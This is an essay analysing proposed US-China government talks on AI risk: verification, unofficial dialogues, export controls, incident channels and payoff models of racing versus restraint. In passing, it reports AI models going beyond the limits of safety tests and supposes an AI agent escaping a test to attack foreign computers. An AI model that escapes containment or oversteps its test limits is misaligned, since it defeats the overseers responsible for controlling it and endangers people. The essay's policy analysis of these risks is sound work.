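Inspectors can take a sample of uranium and measure how close it is to military use. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors contains 3% to 5%, and weapons typically use uranium with about 90%. The line between civilian and military use is less clear than Sullivan suggests, because the same centrifuges can produce both fuel and bomb material, and most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon is done by the time the uranium reaches 20%.

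No such number exists for an AI model. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it or help a criminal break in. The weights, chips and power consumption are the same in both cases, so none of the monitors above could detect the difference. It lies in who is asking and what they do with the answer, and checking that would mean reading users' requests, including confidential ones from companies and governments.

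Inspectors could instead test models for dangerous abilities and require safeguards on those that have them. This is more promising, but somebody has to decide which abilities count and how good the safeguards must be. Baker and colleagues note that a rule about operations or test scores may be easy to check and still fail to prevent the harm governments care about. They also note that small models may be enough for many narrow military tasks. Limits on large training runs would not cover those models.

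Inspections can also be used to steal technology. An inspector can count covered warheads without learning much about how to build one, but an inspector with full access to a model's weights and code could copy the whole model. Daley argues that better AI worsens this problem by helping analysts extract more secrets from the same records. A power log that was harmless one year might reveal details of a rival's training method the next. Each side would then want to release less data, making it harder for the other to be sure the agreement was being kept.

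### Which promises need no verification?

A promise needs no verification if the country relying on it is no worse off when the other side breaks it. Some useful promises meet this condition, but a limit on training does not, because a government that obeys while its rival cheats may fall behind.

The United States and China could share test methods without inspecting each other's data centres. If American researchers send their Chinese counterparts a way to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack, the Chinese researchers can try it and judge whether it works. Brookings recommends limiting the official talks to this kind of exchange of best practices instead of attempting an arms-control deal. But a detailed test for biological weapons might itself contain dangerous information, and a company could train its model to pass a test it knows about without making the model safe.

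Incident warnings would also be useful, even though neither side can verify that the other will report every accident. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in one country and attacks computers in the other. The other side could check and act on a warning that included the agent's methods and the addresses it uses. If no warning came, the victim would be in the same position as before the agreement, provided it had not relaxed its own defences. Even a few honest warnings would therefore help. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed to create an incident channel in September 2026.

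The two governments could also test verification tools together before agreeing to any limits. The American think tank IFP recommended in August 2026 that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The nuclear precedent is encouraging. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it did not take effect for years, partly because Americans doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country used their own instruments to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The treaty took effect in 1990, with stronger verification rules.

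## Who would have to take part in the talks?

Sullivan thinks the meetings that American and Chinese experts have held on military AI since 2019 cannot replace official talks. Those experts have no authority to act for their governments, unlike the American and Soviet scientists who measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. Sullivan also wants AI companies to take part in the discussions, and he assumes that the United States and China are the only AI superpowers.

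### Seven years of unofficial talks

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run the main unofficial series of talks since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). R. David Edelman has attended the talks for seven years. Some participants have held high office. Colin Kahl, who has led the American team, was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, and a former Chinese vice foreign minister chaired the Tsinghua centre when the talks began.

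Participants described their methods in a Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years so that people could speak more freely. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series, thought the memos were among the most useful things they did, because they made it harder for either military to excuse weak safeguards by saying its rival didn't understand the dangers.

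The teams also played war games in which an AI weapon caused an accident. The scenarios did not specify whose weapon it was, and at some meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same side. This let them discuss a dangerous mistake without first arguing over who was to blame.

The teams also produced a glossary. The first six terms they discussed included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They compared each government's published definitions and did not try to agree on shared ones. A glossary is a modest result for five years of meetings, but two governments that promise "human control" each need to know what the other means by it.

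Human control of nuclear weapons is the idea from the unofficial talks most likely to have reached the two governments. The teams had already agreed on the principle weeks before the Geneva talks of May 2024, and Biden and Xi affirmed it that November. Kahl later said he was proud that the presidents had endorsed it. The unofficial talks may have influenced the governments, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Washington had publicly adopted the principle in 2022, so if the talks had an effect, it was probably in Beijing.

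The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a separate series, mainly for scientists. Participants include three winners of computing's Turing Award, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The group first met in England in 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. In an early statement, published in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They have since called for red lines, meaning things no developer should let an AI system do, and for research into systems that are safe by design.

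The scientists' influence is harder to trace. In July 2026 Xi spoke of the risk of losing control of AI, apparently for the first time, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists published by Stanford University. The scientists had met in China a year earlier to discuss much the same risk. But the same discussion cast doubt on whether China's leaders worry about misalignment the way AI safety researchers do. Xi also has Chinese advisers on the subject. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That summer he warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

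### What only governments can do

After the Geneva meeting, the two governments held no official AI talks for more than two years, as Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua team complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026). This was a rough test of Sullivan's claim, because unofficial meetings continued. In April 2026, for example, three American researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*. A professor could suggest the incident channel, but it had to wait for Trump and Xi because someone with authority has to answer it.

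Edelman doesn't dispute this. On the Brookings podcast he said that unofficial talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study, so outsiders can do that work, and officials can then use or ignore the results.

Official approval matters especially in China, where experts need a "green light from the top", according to Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Some Chinese scholars wanted official talks to resume. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for this at Davos in January 2026, according to AI Safety in China.

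Sullivan is right on this point, but official talks are not always useful. Ryan Hass, who has also taken part in the Brookings series, called the Geneva talks "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation. By then the unofficial teams had been meeting for more than four years, but apparently too little of what they had learned reached the people who planned the Geneva talks.

The unofficial talks also have weaknesses. Xiao Qian said in the webinar that new sanctions made the meetings more difficult. According to an article in China-US Focus, most participants in unofficial AI talks come from foreign policy or the military, and few come from the industry. Those from foreign policy or the military are poorly placed to say what an AI company could do.

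### Why Washington cannot speak for OpenAI

If an American negotiator promised that no US company would release a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, that would commit the government, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. To bind a company, the government needs a law, a regulation based on a law, or a contract that the company has signed. A treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and even then Congress would often have to pass another law before a court could enforce it against a private firm.

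In September 2026 the United States still had no formal AI legislation. The Trump administration relied on a nominally voluntary review of new models before release, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. A company that wants government contracts may not feel free to refuse the review. But a US negotiator could not promise Beijing that every company would cooperate, or that the next president would keep the system.

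Chinese officials have more direct control over AI developers than American officials do. Developers in China must register their models and have them tested. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls these rules the most extensive in the world. If Beijing made a promise in the talks, it could probably make compliance a condition of registration much faster than Congress could pass a law. Sheehan doesn't want the United States to copy the system, because parts of it conflict with American ideas about free speech and state power over companies. But he thinks Americans could learn from how it works, since it hasn't dramatically slowed Chinese innovation.

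That control has limits. The early Chinese rules were mainly about controlling information online, so a registered model has not necessarily passed a test for dangerous biology. Regulators also have many companies to watch. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Several of the Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which regulators cannot recall once people have downloaded them.

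Companies also have information that the governments need. When a model breaks out of a test, its developer is often the first to have the records that show how. This has happened with Chinese models as well as American ones. The German Marshall Fund lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that went beyond the intended limits of a safety test. Without reports from the companies, the governments would often have nothing to share through the incident channel.

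Sullivan's second claim therefore holds, though the companies don't need to attend every meeting. Governments could bring engineers as advisers and then turn what they agree on into domestic law, which is the harder step in the United States.

### Calls from industry to slow down

Some people in the industry have asked for government help. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a day later the group had grown to more than 1,200 and included senior executives.

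The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In their view, every company and country is under heavy pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week earlier. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

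Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made more specific proposals. In June he called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for the government to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his essay, Amodei conceded that the measures Anthropic had supported until then, such as transparency laws and chip export controls, were "not enough".

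In September he urged the industry to slow frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk agreed, but Trump rejected the idea. In November Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would place evaluators inside the leading companies and might require them to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. American negotiators currently have no binding limit on US companies that they could ask China to match, and a law like this would give them one.

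Many in China distrust these calls. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, cited experts who said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. A state newspaper has its own reasons to print that, but Anthropic made the accusation easier to believe when it argued, in a paper on the rivalry up to 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. American technology companies also helped spread the idea of a race with China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

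Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, rejected a slowdown at a Hong Kong forum on 2 December. "Development is paramount," he said, according to Faisal's (2026) *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. He wants rules that make AI trustworthy without holding it back. Zhang Hongjiang, a partner at a Chinese investment firm, had sounded closer to Amodei in September, when he said the industry should put more effort into testing models than into making them more capable, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*. Neither man speaks for DeepSeek, Moonshot or the other big Chinese developers, so their remarks are weak evidence of what those companies would accept.

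### Should two countries make rules for everyone?

China officially holds that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated this on 28 September 2026, after a reporter asked whether the new dialogue with Washington meant a change of policy. He said China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). China has also proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Geopolitechs reported that Premier Li Qiang announced it in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

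China may believe in this principle, but it also benefits from it. Many governments are more interested in getting AI than in restraining it, and China can offer them capable models that anyone may download. According to Brookings, in consultations before one of the AI summits of mid-2026, governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. Most other groups put safety first.

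There is a case for including more countries whatever China's motives are. An engineered virus or an escaped AI agent could harm people anywhere, and if only the US and China negotiated, most governments would have no say in the rules meant to prevent that harm. Edelman heard at a UN conference in Geneva that poorer countries feel they are "receivers, not givers" of AI rules. Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua deny that cooperation would create a "G2", or joint rule by the two powers, but they say that no framework can work without both countries.

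Meserole replied that nuclear norms began between two rivals and then spread, and he hoped AI norms would do the same. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would also start with a coalition led by the United States and China. A small group can also move faster. Edelman expects international organisations to struggle even more than national governments to keep up with AI.

The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground supports both sides of this argument. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it, and more than 100 countries later joined. But France and China refused to sign. China denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected the existing nuclear powers, and tested weapons in the atmosphere until 1980. A country that feels excluded from an AI agreement could react the same way.

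That is a good reason to start with measures that require nothing of other countries, such as incident warnings, and to bring in more governments before making rules they would have to follow. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua researchers, suggests a similar path for the nuclear promise. He wants China and the United States to encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and then to take it to the UN.

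On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. His office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes America and China as well as India, Brazil and the European Union, so it is broader than a bilateral deal but much smaller than the UN. Britain can also offer the practical expertise of its AI Security Institute. In early December the compact was still only a plan, and Burnham would need agreement from an American administration that had voted against even a general UN resolution on military AI.

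### Are there only two AI superpowers?

Sullivan's description is accurate for the models themselves. The leading developers are American, their closest rivals are Chinese, and no third country has a company that regularly competes with them. Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3% behind the American ones on benchmark scores in October 2026, according to China Daily.

Computing power is much less evenly divided. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and that China was second with about 15%. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's total and is now old, but the gap was too wide for a small error to explain.

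An agreement that relied on counting chips would also need cooperation from Taiwan, home to the chipmaker TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, although neither place builds leading AI models. Taiwan's cooperation would be especially awkward to arrange, because Beijing claims the island as its territory and would not accept its government as a party to the talks.

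## Can the two countries negotiate on safety while racing each other?

Sullivan helped create America's large advantage in computing power. He wants Washington to keep it while negotiating with Beijing about AI risks. In a mid-2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he said that managed competition, his policy in the later Biden years, still meant the United States should "compete like hell".

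### How Sullivan competed

US officials used to aim to stay only a certain distance ahead of China in sensitive technologies, an approach they called a sliding scale. In speeches in autumn 2022, Sullivan said the United States should instead keep as large a lead as possible. An Asia Society critique calls this the "Sullivan Doctrine". The United States imposed its first sweeping controls on AI chips in October 2022.

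Sullivan argued in the interview that advanced chips help a country build weapons and intelligence tools, so the United States shouldn't sell them to its main competitor. He said it couldn't sell them for civilian use only, because Chinese technology companies have close ties to the military and nobody could enforce the distinction. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, objected that the export controls had started as a way to deny China certain military uses, but their defenders now hoped to limit how many AI systems China could run at all. Sullivan conceded that large language models had changed what the controls needed to cover, but he denied that the policy would keep AI doctors from Chinese patients.

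In *The Tech High Ground*, an essay in the May/June issue of Foreign Affairs, Sullivan (2026) makes the controls part of a wider strategy. He thinks the technology contest has no finish line, so the United States needs lasting strength in industry, in military innovation and in the digital systems other countries use. It also needs a stable relationship with China, which he calls "a core pillar of the approach, not an afterthought". He thinks these aims are compatible because a stronger United States "will have more leverage to secure agreements on risk management". He also argues that safety doesn't slow a country down, because companies and officials adopt AI faster when they trust it.

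By October 2026, Sullivan credited the six-month American lead largely to chips. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said at Harvard that China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and renting chips in foreign data centres bring its effective share closer to 40%. If both percentages are measured against the same total, about nine-tenths of China's effective supply comes from outside its own factories. The lead would then depend heavily on how well Washington enforces its chip rules. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

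China's chipmaking has also improved under the controls. Its leading manufacturer, SMIC, has reportedly produced 5-nanometre-generation chips without the most advanced machines, though at high cost and with many defects, according to Tech Policy Press. As Sullivan points out in reply, Beijing had made a domestic chip industry a top priority before his controls existed, but the controls may still have affected the effort. Rhodium Group judges in *Back to the Future* that they "turbocharged" it.

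### China's answer with rare earths

Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, but China dominates the difficult processing that makes them usable, and it makes most of the strong magnets used in electric motors, drones and missiles. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Some carmakers abroad soon ran short. In October China announced much broader controls, but after Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, it suspended them for a year.

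The tactic seems to have worked. The US loosened its chip policy in December 2025 because it feared more trade disruption, according to The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025).

Sullivan wants the United States and its allies to find other suppliers, which would leave China with fewer "high cards" even if it kept some. He also warns both countries against answering each trade restriction with another. That advice is sensible but hard to follow, because each government believes the other started the dispute. Rare earths also complicate the AI talks, since either side could cancel a safety meeting over a quarrel about tariffs or magnets that has nothing to do with AI.

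### How the value of talks depends on the future of AI

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is Sullivan's most careful account of what talks could achieve. He wrote it with Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the US government. Foreign Affairs published it in late January, a few weeks after the essay on AI risk, and Kritik Bakis reprinted it.

Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people and able to improve itself, or will it level off for a long time? Can rivals copy a breakthrough quickly, or is catching up slow and expensive? Is China racing for the frontier, or investing in using AI widely and copying American advances later? Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

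The value of an agreement to limit development varies most in the four worlds where superintelligence is possible:

| Catching up | China | What Sullivan and Feldman expect |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Racing | Managing risk with China becomes central. A joint limit is conceivable but fragile, because each side distrusts the other and could gain a lot by cheating. |
| Hard | Not racing | The United States can slow down by itself while safety work catches up. |
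| Easy | Racing | A joint limit is still hard to enforce but more viable, because both sides see the danger. They also need each other's help to keep AI from terrorists and rogue states. |
| Easy | Not racing | Holding back is more attractive, but China might race in secret. |

In the four worlds where AI levels off, Sullivan and Feldman worry less about losing control of it and more about its misuse in biology, cyberattacks and war. They say almost nothing about negotiating with Beijing in those worlds. Talks on misuse would still have some value, but a limit on development would serve little purpose.

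Sullivan and Feldman don't say which world they consider most likely. On the first question, Sullivan said in the 2025 interview that superintelligence and extinction were "too imponderable" and that he preferred to work on nearer problems. The answer to the second is mixed, because China seems able to follow American models within months but still struggles to match American hardware.

At least some Chinese companies are now racing for the frontier of AI, whatever the Communist Party intends. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reported that in December 2025 an expert from a leading Chinese university said human-level AI was not driving Party policy. Analysts in a DigiChina forum had likewise concluded that Beijing hoped to win by using AI across the economy. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that by November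 2026 the heads of Chinese AI companies were openly discussing AI that improves itself, and that one company, Zhipu, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

Sullivan and Feldman note that export controls make catching up harder, which has an awkward consequence for Sullivan. If both countries are racing towards superintelligence, successful controls would move them from a world where catching up is easy to one where it is hard and a joint limit is more fragile. The controls might give Washington more leverage, but they would also make a lead more valuable to whichever country had it, increasing the temptation to cheat.

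### Would China use the talks to get chips?

Sceptics of talks can point to Geneva, where the Chinese delegation wanted relief from export controls. Transformer noted reports in August 2025 that Beijing was also pressing Washington to lift controls on the fast memory that AI chips need.

Sheehan and Singer, both at the Carnegie Endowment, say American officials should refuse to make concessions on chips. Sheehan would walk away if chips were all the Chinese side wanted to discuss. Talking doesn't force anyone to concede, and Washington kept its chip controls after the talks in Geneva.

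The Trump administration later loosened the controls, but not because of talks on AI safety. It banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the ban in summer 2025. In December it approved sales of the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. In an essay carried by QOSHE, Colin Kahl, who led the American team in the unofficial talks, attributed the decision to a belief that the sales would earn money and spread American standards without endangering the country's lead. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* accuses the administration of "auctioning access to the highest bidder". Trade policy therefore threatens the controls more than safety talks do.

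It isn't clear how much China would give up in exchange for chips. According to The National Interest, Beijing didn't want the ones Trump offered, because it is trying to become self-sufficient. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratories had learned to live with scarce computing power but still wanted more advanced chips.

### Would talks reveal secrets or slow only the United States?

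Tests for dangerous abilities can reveal dangerous information, so Singer would keep specialist knowledge in fields such as biology out of the talks, along with the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data from a model. Sheehan would weigh how much a technique improves a model's safety against how much it improves its capabilities. If it makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but this comparison is a reasonable rule for officials deciding what to share.

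The United States could also learn from the talks. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said at an event in July 2026 that dialogue is how Americans get "visibility into where China is going", and that without it they would not understand Chinese vulnerabilities, let alone know how to exploit them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade hawks in Washington, but it would worry a Chinese official, who could reasonably respond by sending diplomats instead of engineers, as Beijing did in Geneva. China would also learn about American weaknesses, and Chu gives no reason to think that the United States would learn more than China would.

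The fear that only the United States would slow down has more political support. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument a week later, according to Qi. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but can't do so unless China does, and China won't.

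The weak point is the claim that China won't slow down. It may be true, but Washington can hardly know what Beijing would accept in return for an American slowdown until somebody asks, and asking wouldn't slow either country down.

The United States has also restricted its own companies without any deal with China. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes how the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which kept them off the market for weeks. The government's review of new models exempts Chinese ones that anyone can download. Some of the one-sided restraint that Americans may worry about therefore already exists, and talks are one of the few ways to make it more balanced.

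Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute has a different objection. He thinks America's focus on catastrophic risks lets China offer other countries a more hopeful vision of AI, and so helps spread what he considers China's more dangerous safety culture. But China's appeal abroad comes largely from its cheap and freely available models, and it would keep that appeal even if American diplomats stopped mentioning catastrophe. The United States can also promote its technology in Africa while discussing pathogens with China.

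### Can Beijing accept controls and cooperation together?

Amodei's September 2026 essay urged a slowdown, but it also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's foreign ministry called it fearmongering. To Beijing, the plan looked like an attempt to hold China back first and then negotiate from a position of strength.

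In a 2025 interview, Labenz asked Sullivan whether both countries would have to give up the pursuit of dominance before they could trust each other. Sullivan admitted that his answer would sound evasive. He preferred to leave the question open because nobody yet knew what AI would become, but he wanted to make sure that no other country got so far ahead that it could put the United States at risk without the US being able to respond. A Chinese official could want the same protection for China. Both countries can have it only while neither is far ahead, which is hard to reconcile with an American policy of seeking the largest possible lead.

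Some Chinese experts reject the comparison with the Cold War altogether. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, recalls reminding someone at a meeting in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." It is a fair point. Americans remember arms control as a success, but people in Beijing may associate it with the Soviet collapse.

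Others in China object less to cooperation than to the terms. Shortly before the September 2026 summit, the state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions for talks: the two sides should separate "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and Washington should show that its rules also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already partly meets the second condition and could use the first as a starting point. But much would depend on where the two sides drew the line between security and competition. American officials would probably put advanced chips under security, and Chinese officials would put them under competition.

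In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that Chinese state media responded to Amodei mostly by attacking the way he talked about China and said little about whether AI should slow down. In China's technology and policy circles, they found scepticism about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown could work. Some influential people told them privately that they were increasingly worried about the risks and interested in slowing down as one response. Private remarks to American researchers are weak evidence, but they suggest that a proposal that did not attack China might be better received.

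Beijing's behaviour also suggests that it can cooperate and compete at the same time. It restricts rare earth exports while trading with the United States, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called for common rules to stop "reckless competition" at Davos in 2025, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Cold War also supports Sullivan's case, because Moscow signed arms agreements while Western countries strictly controlled technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Those controls lasted from 1949 until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

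But the Soviet Union had roughly as many nuclear weapons as the United States when it agreed to limit them. China is behind in AI, so a freeze would keep it behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) conclude that Beijing will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently second. They want Washington to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. The threat might work, but it would also confirm what the Global Times has been telling its readers.

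### Are talks too weak without limits on development?

Before the September 2026 summit, Washington reportedly suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress called this insufficient after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. It wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as a genuine threat and set up a regular working group on slowing development. It also proposed that both publish their research on keeping AI under control. The United States could still benefit if only Americans published, because Chinese developers might use the research to make their own models safer.

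Neither president was interested in a slowdown. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Sullivan said in October that he didn't think China was ready for a slowdown agreement either, though he expected some kind of diplomacy to become unavoidable eventually. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, took a similar view and thought the two countries still had plenty to discuss.

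If the two countries can't agree on limits, weak talks are better than none. But the critics are right that exchanging test methods won't stop a race, and officials could use regular meetings as an excuse not to try anything harder.

### Why a stolen model and a slowdown need different bargains

Suppose terrorists want to steal a powerful AI model from a company in either country. Protecting a model costs its country 1 unit. If a country leaves its model unprotected, the expected damage is 3 units to each country, because the attack could happen in either one. The numbers are invented, but they show the structure of the problem. The United States would end up with:

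| | China protects its model | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **US protects its model** | −1 | −4 |
| **US does not** | −3 | −6 |

The United States is 2 units better off protecting its model whatever China does, and the same is true for China, so neither needs a treaty or has to trust the other. Each also gains 3 units when the other improves its security, which gives it a selfish reason to share advice. Sullivan's fear of terrorists fits this pattern, as does the warning in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), carried by QOSHE, that a misused model can do harm no matter where its user lives.

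Now suppose the two governments consider slowing down. A country that races while the other holds back gains a lead worth 5 units, and the other loses 5. Each country that races also creates an expected 3 units of damage for both, for example through a loss of control. If both race, neither gains a lead. The United States would end up with:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0 | −8 |
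| **US races** | +2 | −6 |

Here the United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get −6, although both could have had 0 by holding back. A promise to hold back isn't enough, because each side gains by breaking it and suffers badly if only the other side breaks it. They would need some way to catch cheating before the cheater benefited.

In this example, a country gains by racing only if the lead is worth more than the damage it does to itself by racing. If both governments came to believe that this damage was 6 units instead of 3, each would expect to do better by holding back, even if the other raced. Evidence about danger can therefore produce some of the restraint that a treaty would.

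Beijing's view of the danger may be changing. In November 2026, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival, jacquesthibs reported. The article did not call for a slowdown. According to the Center for American Progress, the Party also has a self-interested reason for concern, because a rogue AI causing chaos across the country could threaten the Party's hold on power.

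The theft example is also too simple. A terrorist doesn't need to steal a Chinese model that anyone can download, and protecting it would mean no longer publishing it. China would lose much more than 1 unit by doing that, because free models help it win users abroad. If the loss were more than 3 units, China would prefer to leave the model unprotected. The United States might then have to offer something in return for protection, even though the danger threatens both countries.

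### Does "AI safety in parallel" fit both dangers?

Sheehan calls his own proposal "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer because that serves its own security, regardless of what the other does. Talks would spread good test methods and show each government what the other is doing. He would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

He doesn't expect the two governments to trust each other. If a Chinese official says that Beijing takes a certain risk seriously, the Americans can't simply believe it. But a few hours of detailed questions would probably show whether the Chinese side had thought hard about the problem and built any safeguards. Sheehan warns that without such contact, each country's leaders will assume the other country is abandoning safety to win.

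This approach suits theft, accidents and most misuse, where each side already gains by acting alone and can gain more by helping the other. It is weaker on restraint. Better information could calm a race driven by exaggerated fears of the rival, or persuade both governments that the danger outweighs the benefits of winning. But if the benefits really are greater, information can't remove the temptation to cheat. Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough and says that both countries would then have to adapt quickly. But a system for catching cheats would take years to build, so Washington and Beijing would need to start well before they knew whether they needed it.

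Like Singer, Sheehan rejects any trade of chips for safety. He argues that safety is a hard and constantly changing problem, and a government that works on it only as a favour to a rival will do it badly. The trade would also be lopsided, because China would keep the chips even if it later broke its promise on safety, and the extra computing power would help it catch up.

This argument is convincing for the shared dangers, because Beijing shouldn't need concessions from Washington to protect itself from terrorists. It is less convincing for a slowdown. China would be giving up its chance to overtake the United States and would almost certainly want something in return, most obviously access to chips. Sullivan's claim that technological strength gives the United States leverage also implies some kind of bargain, since a government can use leverage only by offering something or threatening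 to take something away. He has not said what he would trade. Trump has approved sales of the H200 chip without getting any known safety commitment in return.

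## Did Washington and Beijing start the talks Sullivan asked for?

Washington and Beijing started official talks on AI in 2026. Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits between May and November, and their trade negotiators held a session on it in September. By early December the two governments had agreed to set up a dialogue and to warn each other of AI incidents, but they had published very little about how either arrangement would work.

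### Four months from agreement to first session

The Trump administration showed little interest at first. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper story from the week Trump visited Beijing in May, quotes someone who had urged the incoming team to continue the 2024 dialogue and found its approach "far more laissez-faire". The person said this had all changed in the previous few weeks. Officials told the newspaper that the launch of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments, and that the two sides had quietly discussed an emergency channel before the trip.

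The US and Chinese presidents agreed at the Beijing summit to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He called the countries "two leading AI powers", which is close to Sullivan's "AI superpowers". Guo gave no date for the talks and named no participants.

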